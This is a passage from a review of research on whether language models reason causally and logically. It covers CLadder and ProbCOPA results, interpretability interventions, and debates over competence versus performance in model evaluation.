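Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses the direction they found in its vectors. Removing it from Qwen2.5 7B's last layer reduced the difference between the model's predictions for a question and its reverse by 96.3%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. But they had calculated the direction from the differences between such pairs, so a large effect was likely. Shifting the vector along this direction did not reliably change the model's answers.

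Another experiment replaced the whole vector with one from a question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a vector from a random question. But the replacement was made at the end of the last layer, where this vector alone determines the next word, so the model gave the other question's answer. That answer happened to be right in 24 cases, so the result shows little about causal direction.

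The format of the question greatly affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one event caused the other, and 98.8% when it chose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. A preference for option A, which was always the right arrow, can't explain the difference, because the model scored only about 38% when A was "Yes" and B was "No". The model could still have chosen the arrow that listed the events in the same order as the story. Reversing the order in which half of the stories mention the events would test this.

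Newer models may not have this problem. When allowed to reason, GPT-5.5 did as well on CLadder questions that contradict common sense as on the others.

### How likely is each COPA effect?

A model can choose the right COPA alternative without judging how likely either one is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* introduces ProbCOPA, which tests that judgment with 210 items made by separating the alternatives in 105 effect questions from COPA's test set. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each item 30 times.

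People used the whole scale, and a new group of 30 people gave almost the same average ratings on a sample of 30 items (correlation 0.98). The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely effects but rarely gave ratings near the middle. Having the models reason more did not significantly change their median rating for any item in the sample.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's. This is partly expected, because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like 30 people. Combining the answers of all eight models brought their ratings closer to people's, but a clear difference remained.

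The models usually did more than check whether the two sentences were on the same topic, at least in their written reasoning. In 90 of 100 samples, they considered other things that might have happened. For the premise that a girl looked pale and the possible effect that her father read her a story, DeepSeek-R1 considered that he might instead give her medicine or take her to a doctor.

ProbCOPA could test more directly whether models rely on similarity. If they do, they should rate effects that are close in topic to the premise higher than people do. The study compares the models' ratings with people's, but not with the similarity between premise and effect.

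The difference between people and models here need not conflict with Studdiford and Lupyan's results. In their study, the models that matched people best were not the most accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 matched people less closely because they avoided many common human mistakes.

### What counts as reasoning

Researchers can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether models reason. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, Arkoudas takes content-dependent errors as a sign that models are not really reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues take them as a sign of pattern matching. On this view, anyone who has learned a rule should be able to apply it to any subject, so a model that gets a question right about a mountain and wrong about a painting hasn't learned the rule.

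If a model's accuracy stayed the same when only irrelevant content changed, including on subjects it had never encountered, that would be evidence against its relying on semantic similarity. GPT-5.5's results on CLadder are evidence of this kind, although the model may have learned patterns in the benchmark's templates.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that inference in language models is "purely statistical" and only resembles reasoning because the models learned from human explanations. It argues that when models occasionally outscore people, this is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns. It also criticizes models for asserting a statement in one context and denying it in another. Consistent answers would answer that criticism, but no test score could refute the broader claim, because it concerns the process that produces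 the answers.

Studdiford and Lupyan reply that by this standard people don't reason either. Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments partly by their content. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews studies of this effect in people and more recent studies that found it in language models. People also sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, although they can state the rule for even numbers.

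Studdiford and Lupyan allow that people and models can also represent abstract relations, but they think everyday causal reasoning relies mostly on pattern matching, since the right answer often depends on the particular objects involved. They say they would have been tempted to dismiss people's errors as lapses if the errors had been sporadic or unpredictable. Their experiment would also have counted against their account if removing abstraction-sensitive heads had reduced the match with people more than removing content-sensitive ones. The most accurate models are still a difficulty for the account, because nobody outside the companies can examine the inside of a model like GPT-5.2 to see whether it answers in the same way.

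A different response separates competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular test. A student may perform well only by cheating, or perform badly from nerves despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence but neglect the possibility that a competent model can perform badly.

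They describe three reasons a competent model can fail. The test may require some unrelated skill, the model may have too little opportunity to compute before answering, or another process inside the model may interfere. Letter puzzles illustrate the first. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools.

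This kind of defense could excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can count with a computer program should solve the scrambled puzzles. Some of the COPA results pass such a test. On BCOPA-CE, Hosseini and colleagues' RoBERTa models did better once the input indicated the question type, and DeBERTa did better after Han and Wang changed the training loss.

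Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model's competence depends on how general its method is, not on how closely that method resembles a person's. A model that had memorized a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. Evidence that a model got its correct answers from something like the table would therefore count against competence, even if it scored highly. They recommend combining behavioral tests with studies of the model's internal mechanisms to find out which kind of method it uses.

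*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a simpler measure, which treats the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Researchers can measure both, but the probabilities can reflect a shortcut too. If a model assigns a high probability to the sentence about the hammer because hammers and broken toes often appear together, that probability isn't evidence of causal reasoning.

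*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which a model is competent only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording. The model is given facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to answer a question about the people at the two ends of the line. The equivalent version changes some facts to the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the list.

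With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both the original and the equivalent wording right in only 56.8% of pairs. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort was right more than 99% of the time on both versions with up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the equivalent one.

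Under this definition, a test can show that a model lacks competence but can never fully prove competence, because there is always a longer line to try. Jiang and Zhai also note that a failure does not show whether the model reasoned badly or lost track of a fact in a very long list. They did not test people, and few people would get every answer right with 2,048 names without pen and paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.
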